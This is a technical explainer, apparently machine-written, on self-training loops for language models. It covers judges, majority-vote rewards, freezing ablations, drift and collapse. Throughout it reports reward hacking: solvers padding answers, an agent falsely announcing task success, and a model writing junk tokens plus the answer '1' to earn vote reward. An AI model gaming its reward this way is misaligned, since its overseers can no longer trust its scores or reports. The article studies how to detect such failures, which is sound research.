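# Detecting drift and reward hacking in language models that train themselves, by freezing parts of the loop

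## How a closed training loop works and how it goes wrong

A language model can learn from its own attempts at a task as long as something scores them. Usually people supply both the tasks and the means of scoring. A math problem comes with a known answer, a programming problem comes with tests, and a short program checks the model's output against them. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works well, but every new problem needs a new answer or test, and expert answers are expensive. Many useful tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, also have no single right answer.

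A closed loop gets round the shortage by having a model supply some or all of the tasks, rewards or judgements used in training. Three roles recur. The *task generator*, also called the challenger or proposer, writes problems. The *solver* answers them, and the purpose of the loop is to improve the solver's ability. The *judge* is a model that scores the answers. One network can play all three roles under different prompts, or each role can have its own network.

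*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "closed loop" for systems that generate, validate and apply their own improvements without human review. The wider sense of the term is more useful for experiments, because one part of a loop can be closed while people still supply the rest. The survey also distinguishes verifiers, such as proof checkers, which have a guarantee of soundness, from judges, which don't. It describes the evaluator as the recurring bottleneck in every kind of self-improvement it covers.

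Closed training loops owe much to game-playing systems. AlphaZero learned chess and go by playing against itself, and the rules determined who won, so the score didn't depend on a model's judgment. Most language tasks lack such rules. In 2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* had one model write answers, score them, and train on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring attempts. A successor, Meta-Rewarding, also trained the model to judge better. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of these systems still relied on prompts written by people. In 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the best-known "zero-data" self-play systems, removed that reliance by having a pretrained model invent its own training problems.

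By 2026 some loops trained every role at once. *J-Zero* (2026) describes one in which the task generator, solver and judge all learn together without external data. The literature has also grown. The main sample that Chen and colleagues collected has fewer than ten papers a quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026, though their search favoured busy recent topics. The question of who scores the work now arises well beyond these experiments. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. A Claude-based agent catalogued the 15,000 tasks behind this measure, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the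 risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

### One cycle of training

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete training cycle for a system called R-Few. The system has a task generator and a solver, both copies of the same pretrained model, and its training reward uses no separate judge model. The example below follows a slightly simplified version of the paper's procedure, with invented numbers.

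The task generator goes first. It writes a group of candidate questions, and the solver attempts each of them several times. Suppose that on one question the solver makes eight attempts, five of which end in the answer 12 while the other three scatter. Nobody has an answer key for a question that did not exist a minute ago, so the most common answer stands in for one. The solver's estimated success rate, p, is then 5/8, or 0.625. The generator's reward for the question is

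1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|,

which comes to 0.75, less a penalty if the question repeats earlier ones. A question on which all eight attempts agree earns nothing. A malformed question earns a negative reward. The generator's weights then move so as to make well-rewarded questions likelier.

The solver is trained next. A filter, or *data gate*, keeps the questions of medium difficulty and discards those that are too easy or too hard. The solver answers the remaining questions and receives a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the vote and 0 otherwise. Training on these rewards updates the solver's weights, and the cycle repeats with a slightly different generator and solver. In a loop with a judge, a model that reads and scores each answer replaces the vote, and the judge's weights may also be updated once per cycle.

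Both updates in R-Few use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which is common across this literature. Yang and colleagues give its steps. The algorithm samples a group of answers to one question, scores each, and computes an *advantage* for each answer:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

In the example, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each of the five matching answers gets an advantage of about +0.77, and each of the other three gets about −1.29. The update makes the tokens in the matching answers more probable and the tokens in the other three less probable. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of any token, and a penalty discourages the solver from moving far from a reference model. An older method, PPO, usually trains a second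 large network to predict the expected score. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves the memory that network would need.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. If the five matching answers are all wrong, the update makes that wrong answer more likely, and on the next attempt perhaps six of eight will match, which raises the reward.

If a judge becomes more lenient and adds 0.1 to the reward of every answer in a group, the group mean also rises by 0.1. Subtracting the mean therefore leaves the advantages unchanged, and the solver learns what it would have learned anyway, even though the reward curve rises. A judge's growing leniency harms the solver only when it raises some answers' rewards more than others'.

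### The vocabulary of failure

A loop's *internal reward* is the score it computes for itself and trains on. In the cycle above, this is the share of answers that match the vote. *External capability* is performance on a fixed test whose answers come from outside the loop, such as a published set of competition problems. A model may still help mark the test, because this doesn't let the loop change the answer key. For example, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether final answers on their mathematics benchmarks were equivalent to the known ones.

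If 90% of a solver's answers match the vote and a person who checks the same answers finds 55% of them correct, the *internal-external gap* is 0.35. Researchers also use the phrase more loosely for the growing distance between a reward curve and a benchmark curve. That distance takes less work to measure but is harder to interpret, because the two curves come from different questions and can separate just because the loop's own questions got easier.

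*Drift* is a change in a component's behavior over training. For example, a judge has drifted if it gives the same stored essay 0.6 in the first week and 0.7 in the third. *Non-stationarity* means that a learner's tasks or rewards keep changing, as when a solver trains on simple equations in round one and on geometry in round four. A healthy loop has a lot of non-stationarity, because the curriculum has to change as the solver improves.

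*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure. If the judge scores long answers higher, a solver may learn to pad. An agent that operates a computer may learn to announce success whether or not it has finished the task. Presumably for this reason, ZeroGUI, one of the systems that Yang and colleagues review, gives its scorer the instructions and the screenshots but not the agent's own claim to have finished. ZeroGUI also runs the scorer several times and counts a success only when the verdicts are unanimous.

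A solver has reached a *plateau* if its score on the external test climbs from, say, 50% before training to 56% in three rounds and then stays there. It has *collapsed* if its score instead ends at 35%. Yu and colleagues also describe a "diversity collapse", in which the generated tasks narrow towards familiar material. This narrowing may or may not reduce the solver's capability.

Yu and colleagues say that unguided self-play often plateaus quickly and sometimes deteriorates. They attribute this to the narrowing of tasks and to what they call concept drift, in which a model reinforces its own biases round after round. Their results also show that such loops help at first. On a four-billion-parameter model, R-Zero raised the average over nine benchmarks from 41.9 to 48.2. R-Few reached 50.7 with an *anchor*, a small amount of outside information, which in this case was 5% of a collection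 of 232,000 questions with answers. The anchor seems to help, but the final scores alone don't show whether it did so by repairing the tasks, by repairing the voted answers, or by adding good training data.

Yang and colleagues describe the solver, generator and evaluator in these loops as tightly coupled, so the three may adapt to one another while performance under independent criteria stalls or declines. This adaptation can look just like progress from inside the loop.

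### What a rising reward can mean

An internal reward is an average over tasks, answers and scores. It can rise because the solver improved, the tasks became easier, or the judge became more lenient. The reward curve alone does not show which of these happened, but saved copies of the earlier components make it possible to tell them apart to some extent.

In an invented example, a loop's average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.80. To keep changes in the tasks from affecting the comparison, the experimenter has the old and new solvers answer the same fixed set of problems. The old judge scores the old solver's answers at 0.60 and the new solver's at 0.66. The new judge scores the new solver's answers at 0.80. By this calculation, the change in answers accounts for 0.06 of the rise and the change in judge for the remaining 0.14.

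However, the split depends on the order of comparison. The experimenter could equally have changed the judge first and the answers second. That calculation uses a fourth score, the new judge's score for the old answers, which might be 0.70.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| New answers | 0.66 | 0.80 |

By this second route the judge accounts for 0.10 and the answers for 0.10. Neither route is the correct one. They differ by 0.04 because the new judge raises the scores of the new answers more than those of the old ones. We would expect this if the solver has learned what the new judge overrates, but also if the new judge has become better at recognising real improvements that the old one missed. Averaging the two routes gives single figures of 0.12 for the judge and 0.08 for the answers, but the four scores are more informative. If the tasks also changed,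 there would be eight scores and six possible orders, which is a good reason to hold the tasks fixed.

The old judge scores the new answers 0.06 higher, but even this modest gain doesn't prove that the solver got better. Before the judge changed, the solver may have learned to write answers that the old judge overrates. Checking this requires correct answers from outside the loop.

### Freezing one part of the loop

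Re-scoring cannot show how the solver would have developed under a fixed judge, because the new answers came from a solver trained with a judge that changed. The experimenter needs a second run to find that out. In a *freezing ablation*, the experimenter stops updating one component while the others keep learning, then compares the result with the ordinary run, in which every component is *live*. If the frozen-judge run keeps improving on the external test and the live run collapses, the judge's updates probably caused the collapse.

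Freezing the judge can also limit improvement. *J-Zero* includes a variant with a frozen judge and concludes from the comparison that continued training of the judge sustains improvement. The proposed explanation is that a co-evolving judge keeps its standard above the solver's current level, so its scores still distinguish better answers from worse ones. With GRPO, if the judge can no longer tell the solver's answers apart, it gives them all the same score, every advantage is zero, and the solver learns nothing from them.

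A freezing ablation measures the effect of one component's updates only within a particular loop. Each component trains on what the others produce, so freezing one changes the training data for the rest. The result also depends on when the component is frozen, because a judge frozen at the start differs from one frozen halfway through.

The word "frozen" causes some confusion because many loops routinely freeze components during training. In the R-Few cycle, the solver's weights are frozen while the generator trains, and vice versa. Rubric ARM and RUBRIC ARROW, two systems in the survey by Yang and colleagues, alternate in a similar way between training a model that writes scoring criteria and a judge that applies them. Alternating keeps each update manageable, but it doesn't test for drift or reward hacking, because every component has changed by the end of the run. Readers who see a "frozen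 judge" in a method's description should therefore check whether the judge is trained again later.

A *stored label* is an answer key computed once before training, and later outputs cannot change it. A *frozen scorer* is a fixed model that still scores whatever new text the solver produces. Although both are frozen, the solver has many more ways to exploit the scorer.

Suppose the stored label for a problem is 12. The solver earns the reward only by answering 12. It may get there by bad reasoning, but it can't earn the reward by making a persuasive case for 15. If the label is wrong, the solver learns a wrong answer to that problem, and the damage is roughly as large as the share of wrong labels. A frozen scorer, by contrast, gives a score to any text, including texts quite unlike those its makers had in mind. Some of those texts are bad answers that it scores highly, and training pushes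 the solver towards whatever scores highly. The solver can therefore hack the scorer even if the scorer's weights never change.

Yang and colleagues note that when a model trains on a fixed set of preferences, the set covers the answers the model used to give but may cover its later answers poorly. A frozen scorer can have the same problem if the solver starts giving answers that the scorer could never judge well.

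Stored labels are also limited, because they cover only problems that existed when someone computed the labels. A loop with a live task generator produces new problems every round, and each needs a new label. If the current solver supplies that label by majority vote, the label can change whenever the solver does, so it isn't fixed the way a stored label is.

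## A toy loop in which every quantity can be computed

Experiments on language models can only estimate external capability, because nobody can check every answer a model might give. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Jean Michel Sarr, 2026) avoids this problem by using a closed loop so small that a computer can list everything the solver could write.

Each output is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sequences. The loop has no prompts and no language. A fixed function, q*, assigns every sequence a true quality, and the judge has no access to q*. The solver, which Sarr calls the policy, is a small recurrent network that gives each sequence a probability. The judge is another small recurrent network, which Sarr trained beforehand until its scores partly agreed with q*. In the ordinary run, the solver trains on the judge's scores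 while the judge keeps training on the solver's outputs.

Sarr tracks four quantities:

- **True quality** is the average of q* over all 4,096 sequences, weighted by the solver's probability of writing each one. It is the toy's external capability.
- **Perceived quality** is the same average with the judge's score in place of q*. It is the toy's internal reward.
- **Judge alignment** is the Spearman rank correlation between the judge's scores and q*. It compares each sequence's position in the judge's ranking with its position in the true one. With no ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where d is the difference between the two positions and n is 4,096. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.
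- **Policy entropy** measures how varied the solver's outputs are. It is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each sequence. A solver that writes all 4,096 equally often has an entropy of 12 bits, and one that always writes the same sequence has an entropy of zero.

All four are exact for a given pair of networks. The networks' random starting weights still affect the outcome, so Sarr ran the baseline with five seeds.

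### The ordinary run

True quality rises sharply in the first iteration and then almost stops. Most seeds reach roughly the same level, but one settles much lower. Entropy collapses almost immediately, and by iteration 3 the solver writes nearly the same sequence every time. The judge's alignment falls fastest at the start and never recovers. Perceived quality still climbs until the end of the run.

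*The Path Forward*, an earlier post by Sarr, reports that several self-improvement methods for language models stop improving after three or four rounds. The toy loop stops improving after one round, which Sarr attributes to its world being so small that the solver's outputs narrow almost immediately.

The loss of entropy helps explain why the solver gets stuck. Take a simplified solver with one adjustable number for each sequence. A standard reinforcement-learning update changes that number in proportion to

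probability of the sequence × (its score − the average score).

Suppose the judge scores one sequence a full point above the average. If the solver writes all sequences equally often, this one has a probability of about 0.00024. If the solver now mostly writes one other sequence, and the better sequence's probability has fallen to 0.00001, training pushes the solver towards the better sequence 24 times more weakly. The solver may then never find it, even though the judge scores it correctly.

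This may not carry over to language models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that gradients vanish when a model is nearly deterministic, but that language models rarely get that close to deterministic.

The solver barely changes after iteration 3, so most of the later rise in perceived quality must come from the judge giving higher scores to a sequence that the solver already writes. The judge's scores and q* may not share a scale, so the directions of the two curves are more informative than the distance between them.

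### Seven versions of the loop

*The Path Forward* had proposed slower judges, groups of judges, resets and outside checks as ways to stabilise such loops, so Sarr had these remedies in mind before running the experiment. The table gives each version's average result at the end of training.

| Version | What happens to the judge | True quality | Judge alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Trains after every solver update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
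| Frozen judge | Never trains once the loop starts | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Slower updates | Trains once per 10 solver updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Slower updates with correction | As above, plus correction from a small set of true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Ensemble | Several judges, whose average score trains the solver | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Periodic resets | Returns towards its starting state at intervals | 1.770 | 0.718 |
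| Oracle anchor | Trains with continuous correction towards q* | 2.214 | 0.993 |

The oracle version shows that better sequences exist than those the baseline writes at its plateau, and that this solver can learn to write them. It isn't a practical method, since anyone who had q* could train the solver on it directly. The gap of 0.620 between the oracle and the baseline can't be attributed to drift alone, because continuous correction prevents drift and also repairs the errors the judge had at the start.

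The alignment figure for periodic resets matches the frozen judge's to three decimal places, probably because the final measurement came just after a reset. If so, readers can infer little from it about how far the judge drifted between resets. Sarr found that resets helped some runs explore and destabilised others.

In a related experiment on language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a "gold-standard" reward model as the truth and restarted the solver instead of the judge. Starting each round from the base model was the most robust option, but it limited how much the solver could improve. Repeatedly retraining the reward model brought it closer to the gold standard, although the gains began to level off after three rounds.

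### Reading the frozen judge against the live one

The loops with frozen and live judges end at almost the same true quality, 1.610 and 1.594, but updating the judge affects the other measures. With a live judge, alignment drops to 0.449 and the solver's outputs collapse to nearly a single sequence, whereas with a frozen judge, alignment stays at 0.718 and the outputs remain more varied.

The frozen judge probably limits the solver through its original errors, since the sequence it scores highest may not be the best one. Rank correlation is a poor measure of this kind of error because it counts all 4,096 sequences equally. A judge that ranked everything correctly except the best sequence, which it placed in the middle of the list, would still have an alignment above 0.999, but a solver trained on its scores would be steered away from that sequence. *J-Zero* describes a frozen judge limiting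 a language-model loop in a different way, because its scores stop separating good answers from bad ones.

Even a perfect ranking does not guarantee fast learning. Razin and colleagues took the reward model that served as ground truth in their experiment and shrank the differences between its scores without changing their order. A language model trained on these scores improved more slowly than models trained on less accurate rewards with larger differences. So it is not too surprising that alignment does not predict quality in Sarr's table, where the slower judge has lower alignment than the frozen one but a much better solver.

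The slower judge also changes how we should read the freezing ablation. Quality ends at 1.610 when the judge never updates, 1.912 when it updates once for every ten solver updates, and 1.594 when it updates with every solver update. Comparing only the frozen and fully live runs shows almost no net effect and misses the benefit of updating the judge more slowly than the solver.

Sarr argues that a slower judge gives the solver more time to explore before the judge drifts. This explains why the slower judge beats the live one, but not why it beats the frozen judge, which doesn't drift at all. The updates must help somehow, but it is hard to say how, because Sarr doesn't specify what target the judge trains towards. They may have given the judge useful information about the sequences the solver was writing. Or small changes in the judge's scores may have kept the solver from settling on the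 sequence that the frozen judge scores highest, much as random noise might.

A run with a frozen judge and a bonus for varied outputs would help separate these explanations. If it also reached about 1.9, the loss of variety would look like the main problem, and the judge's updates would matter mostly because they affect variety. *The Path Forward* had suggested such a bonus, but Sarr reports no run that combines it with a frozen judge.

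### How much weight the differences can bear

The baseline average includes one seed that did much worse than the rest. Sarr says the ensemble removed this outlier without raising the level at which the other runs settle. If that level is the ensemble's average of 1.747, the bad run must have ended at about 0.98, since four runs at 1.747 and one at 0.98 average 1.594. This is only an estimate, because Sarr gives no final scores by seed. On these numbers, nearly half of the slower judge's lead over the baseline comes from avoiding one bad run. A typical live run would also finish above the frozen average, so the near-tie between the live and frozen averages may be partly due to the bad run.

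Sarr also tried several settings for most of the remedies and reports the best of each:

- Slower updates: once every 2, 5 or 10 solver updates.
- Slower updates with correction: three update rates and two sizes of labelled set, which make up to six combinations.
- Ensemble: three or five judges.
- Periodic resets: every three or five iterations.

Picking the best setting favours methods with more settings to choose from. If six settings are equally good and their measured averages differ only by chance, the best one will look about 1.27 standard errors too high on average. For three settings the figure is 0.85. The reconstructed baseline runs have a standard error of about 0.15, so choosing from six settings instead of three would add roughly 0.06, which is close to the correction step's advantage of 0.065 over slower updates alone. The noise in those versions may well be smaller, but given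 this calculation there is little reason to be confident that the correction added anything.

The correction step also uses true labels for a random set of outputs, which a fully closed loop lacks. The best result came from a 5% set, or about 205 labels if that means 5% of all possible sequences. Sarr calls the step a toy version of the method in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), but in that method the model compares its own judgements and has no true labels to correct them. After two rounds of judge training, the average score it gave to answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. Sarr's result is therefore evidence about anchors, but provides little evidence about whether a judge can correct itself.

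The experiment comes from one researcher's blog post and covers only one size of output space and one type of network. Sarr acknowledges these limits and has published the code, configurations and seeds so others can check the results. The experiment shows that perceived quality can keep rising after true quality has stalled, since every quantity is computed exactly, but its ranking of the remedies is much less certain.

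The slower judge receives only a tenth as many updates as the baseline judge over a run of the same length, so it might fail in the same way if the run were longer.

### Update speed in language models

Experiments on *self-distillation* vary update speed in real language models. In self-distillation, the solver learns from a teacher, which is usually a copy of the solver given extra help, such as a successful answer to the same question. The solver trains to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of the solver's answer. The teacher doesn't give a score as a judge does, but it raises a similar problem. It may fall behind the solver if it never changes, or copy the solver's mistakes if it changes too quickly.

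In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice chemistry questions, using the known answers to decide which attempts had succeeded. When they replaced the teacher with the current solver at every step, the model's answers grew uncontrollably long within about ten steps. Replacing the teacher every two steps led to a collapse at step 87 and a final accuracy of 22.5%. Final accuracy was between 60% and 67% with intervals of 3 to 20 steps, 69.7% with a teacher that never changed, and 75.5% with an interval of 50 steps. This looks similar to Sarr's result, in that occasional updates beat both extremes, but the run with the 50-step interval lasted only 100 steps, so only the replacement at step 50 had time to affect training.

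When Guo and colleagues extended the run to 300 steps, accuracy under the 50-step schedule peaked at 74.4% at step 187 and fell to zero by step 189. They trace the collapse to step 150, when the schedule copied an unstable solver into the teacher. Training under this schedule collapsed with all three seeds they tried on chemistry and all three on biology. On chemistry, the run whose teacher never changed finished at 72.5%. The 50-step schedule had looked like the best choice in a short run, and the worry is that the same is true of Sarr's slower judge.

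The best result, 80.6%, came from a rule that replaced the teacher only after a minimum wait, and only if the solver's reward had improved and its answer lengths were stable. The rule replaced the teacher three times, the last at step 130, and then kept it frozen for the rest of the run. Without the reward condition, training collapsed at step 218. The timing of updates seems to matter, as well as their average rate.

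Other experiments found different best speeds. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) used a model of the same size and family on competition mathematics. Updating the teacher at every step gave the highest accuracy, 65.97%, and a frozen teacher did worst. On all three datasets in *Self-Distilled Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026), a frozen teacher beat one that absorbed 5% of the solver's weights at each update. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found that a frozen teacher was stable but weaker, that using the current solver as its own teacher made training diverge, and that a running average of the solver's past weights worked best. These loops differ in their tasks and in the help they give the teacher, so Sarr's ratio of ten solver updates to one judge update is unlikely to suit all of them.

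## Majority-vote rewards with live and with stored labels

In the self-distillation experiments, the teacher was a separate copy of the solver, so it could change at a different rate from the solver. With a majority-vote reward, the solver's own most common answer is the label, so the label can change whenever the solver does. There is no separate judge network to freeze, but an experimenter can take the vote once before training and store the resulting labels. The main experiments with this reward use fixed sets of published problems, so runs with live and stored labels can be identical except for whether the labels change during training.

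Majority voting can provide a usable reward because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose a solver gets a problem right on 40% of its attempts and spreads the other 60% over a dozen wrong answers. The vote will nearly always pick the right answer, and training towards the vote makes that answer more frequent. The reward is less reliable on problems where the wrong attempts tend to give the same answer.

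### One step with sixteen answers

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. The solver makes 16 attempts, of which ten end in 15 and six end in 12, so the live label is 15. The share of matching answers is 0.625, as in the R-Few example, so the advantages in the first row of this table are the same as in that example. The other rows show what the same attempts would earn under three possible stored labels.

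| Label | Each of the ten wrong answers | Each of the six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Live vote: 15 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Stored label: 12 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| Stored label: 15 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Stored label: 9 | 0 | 0 |

With the live label, the update makes the wrong answer more probable and the right answer less probable. A stored label of 12 has the opposite effect. A stored label of 9 matches no attempt, so every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing.

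The stored label comes from the same model at an earlier point, though, not from a better source. On the first step, the live and stored labels therefore agree except where chance changed a close vote. Beyond that, they differ only once the solver's most common answer has changed. Suppose the correct answer is 12. Rewarding agreement with the stored label pulls back a solver that has slipped from 12 to 15, but penalises one that has improved from 15 to 12.

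### Where the reward leads

A short calculation shows what happens if training on one question continues for a long time. Give the solver one adjustable number, θ, for each possible answer, and let the probability of an answer be proportional to e^θ. Suppose also that the group of attempts is large enough for the vote always to pick the likeliest answer, m. The expected reward is then simply p_m, the probability of that answer. Following the gradient of p_m raises θ_m at the rate p_m(1 − p_m) and changes the θ of any other answer k at the rate −p_m p_k. The difference between the two therefore grows at the rate

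p_m × (1 − p_m + p_k),

which is always positive. The likeliest answer stays the likeliest, its lead over every rival keeps growing, and its probability approaches 1. Whether the answer is true appears nowhere in the calculation.

The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the vote always picks the solver's most likely answer. If a solver answers 15 with probability 0.625 and 12 otherwise, then in groups of 16, 12 wins outright about 10% of the time and ties about 12% of the time. When 12 wins the vote, the reward shifts the solver toward 12, but this happens too rarely to reverse the trend toward 15.

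Another assumption is that training has neither the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model nor anything else that holds the solver near its starting point. If that penalty has weight β and the label stays the same, training settles where the odds of the favoured answer are e^(1/β) times their starting value. With a typical β of 0.001, that factor is e^1000, so the penalty may slow the process but hardly limits where it ends.

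The calculation also assumes that training on one question affects only that question. This is false of a language model, which uses the same weights for every question. Training can therefore teach the model to give one fixed answer to everything, and a solver that does this always agrees with itself. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could earn full reward under majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. A solver that answered everything correctly would also earn full reward, so the reward alone doesn't favor either one. But a fixed answer is easier to learn than the solutions to thousands of problems.

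### The collapse under live labels

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. At each step the solver answered 16 problems 32 times each. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but the signs are the same. In the 16-answer example it would give +0.40 and −0.67.

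Training used three collections of problems: 12,000 from the MATH dataset, 919 from past years of AIME, an American competition, and 17,398 from DAPO, a set of mostly harder competition problems. The external test averaged accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. A parallel run on each collection used the true answers.

On MATH and AIME, training on votes did about as well as training on true answers. With vote training, the solver's best score was roughly double the untrained model's on all three collections. On DAPO, however, its test accuracy peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75% of what the true-answer run eventually reached, and then fell while the true-answer run kept improving.

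The internal reward and the solver's divergence from the original model both jumped at almost the same moment as the accuracy fell. By step 1,200 the solver was getting the reward by writing a few incoherent tokens followed by the final answer 1, whatever the question.

One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps at 16 problems a step, so the solver had seen roughly half of the problems once when the decline began. Memorising labels from earlier passes therefore can't be the cause. Training on MATH also collapsed, after more than two passes. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that hard problems cause collapse sooner because agreeing on an answer is much easier than solving them.

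### What storing the labels changed

In a further run on the same model, Shafayat and colleagues froze the labels. They stored the untrained model's majority-vote answer to each problem, then trained a solver against those answers. Training was much more stable than with live labels, and performance was comparable. They conclude that updating the labels during training may bring little benefit and can cause instability.

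This comparison is about as well controlled as a freezing ablation can be, since the problems, the model and the voting method all stayed the same. The evidence is still thin, because the paper reports the result only as a plotted curve, without numerical values, and doesn't give the number of seeds.

Stored labels block the shortcut. Suppose 2% of them are 1. A solver that always answers 1 then has an average reward of 0.02, far below what it received when it tried to solve the problems. Under live labels, the same solver has an average reward of 1. With stored labels the solver can raise its reward only by changing its answers, whereas with live labels it can also do so by changing the labels.

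Wrong stored labels are permanent, so a solver that becomes more accurate than the labels loses reward when it correctly answers a mislabeled question. This seems to put a hard limit on what the solver can learn.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report an experiment suggesting that this ceiling is less strict for ability on new problems. They replaced some of the true answers in training sets with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is the kind of label a bad vote would store. With 30% or fewer of the labels wrong, test performance in most settings stayed close to that of a run with no wrong labels. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with as many as 70% wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, got worse once half the labels were wrong.

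So a solver can learn from an answer key that is less accurate than the solver becomes. However, the comparison favors stored votes, because Rahman and colleagues chose at random which problems got a wrong label. Real voting errors concentrate on hard problems, so a stored key could leave the solver with few correct labels for the problems it most needs to learn.

### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

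Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that a model can improve even when most of its labels are wrong because training sums the gradients from a whole batch of questions into one update to the shared weights. They estimate that, at ordinary batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label does harm only if its gradient points in the same direction as those of many other wrong labels.

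The argument rests on how vectors add. If B vectors all have length 1 and the average cosine between pairs of them is ρ, the length of their sum is

√(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ)).

The length of the sum grows as the square root of B when ρ = 0, but eventually in proportion to B when ρ is positive. In a four-billion-parameter Qwen model before training, gradients computed from true answers had an average cosine of about 0.022 on questions where the vote was right. The errors that voting introduced had an average cosine of 0.0004 or less, about what a random reward would produce. In a simplified batch where 100 of 256 labels are wrong and every vector has length 1, the errors add up to a length of about 10, while the 256 useful gradients add up to about 41.

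Wilson and colleagues checked this by corrupting rewards in two ways on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the expected update still pointed in the same direction as the true-answer update. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length, the cosine between the two updates fell to 0.29. With 31% flipped by that rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true-answer update. The direction of the update depended much more on whether the errors had something in common than on how many there were.

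They measured gradients on five Qwen and Llama models before training and found that the expected vote update and the true-answer update pointed in the same direction in all five, within measurement error. They then trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen model once on votes and once on true answers, using the same 256 problems at each step. Of 66 hard test problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer by step 20 of the vote run, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would change. None of these problems gave the solver a training signal, so the corrections must have come from training on other problems, a benefit of shared weights that the single-question calculation leaves out.

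The two runs still differed in how accurate the model was when it voted over 64 attempts. Wilson and colleagues measured this on 500 MATH problems. Voting accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote training and to 84.5% with true answers. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 points with vote training and 26.2 points with true answers. Vote training mostly taught the solver to give on its first attempt the answer it would have given by vote, and improved the voted answers much less.

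The internal-external gap, the reward minus accuracy on the same answers, also widened in the vote run, from 0.09 to 0.15. In the true-answer run it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. Training accuracy in the two runs was indistinguishable through step 15, so the gap can widen before a solver does worse.

The account also suggests that voting should fail if the solver starts giving the same answer to many different questions, because the wrong labels across a batch then all reward the same behaviour and their errors no longer cancel. This fits the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed. Wilson and colleagues didn't train for long enough to see one, with two runs for each reward, each lasting 26 steps, or 52 weight updates. Even in these short runs, the errors were already building up a little faster than pure noise would. Errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared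 with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for true-answer gradients.

Batch size may matter too. They estimate that the shared direction in the four-billion-parameter model's true-answer gradients starts to dominate at around 40 or 50 questions per batch. Shafayat and colleagues used 16, so errors had less chance to cancel within a step. But batch size can't be the whole explanation, because vote training has also collapsed with batches of 128.

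### The price of old labels

To test what a stored key would have done at step 20, Wilson and colleagues also relabelled the solver's current answers with the original model's majority vote. These old labels were right on 33% of problems, against 35% for the live labels, but they delivered only 63% of the true-answer update, against 98%. From their figures, the old labels also turned the update about 25 degrees away from the true-answer direction, compared with 14 degrees for the live labels. They link the difference to the solver becoming more consistent, which makes its current votes a better fit for its current answers.

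This need not contradict the stored-label run, in which performance was comparable, because the two measurements cover different stretches of training. Wilson and colleagues measured the quality of a single update at step 20, when the live labels were still working well, while Shafayat and colleagues trained long enough for the live labels to fail. A weaker update also may not slow training in proportion, because common optimisers rescale their steps, which offsets much of a uniform shrinkage. The model probably does learn more per step from live labels at first, but stored labels are safer later on.

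### A key that changes slowly

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compromise between live and stored labels. In one version of the method, a second copy of the solver acts as a teacher and answers each question eight times. The teacher's majority vote becomes the label, and the solver trains on that label with GRPO. After every step, the teacher's weights move towards the solver's, by 1% of the way at the start of training and 0.01% at the end. The teacher therefore keeps up with the solver's early improvements but is almost frozen by the time the solver is most likely to go wrong.

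They compared this slow teacher with one that never changes. The frozen teacher takes a new vote each time a question comes up, but it does not take the solver's answers as input, so the solver cannot influence the label. It is therefore much closer to a stored label than to a frozen scorer.

The table averages their scores on four mathematics benchmarks: MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024.

| Solver and training problems | Before training | Live vote | Frozen teacher | Slow teacher | True answers |
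|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 31.2 | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
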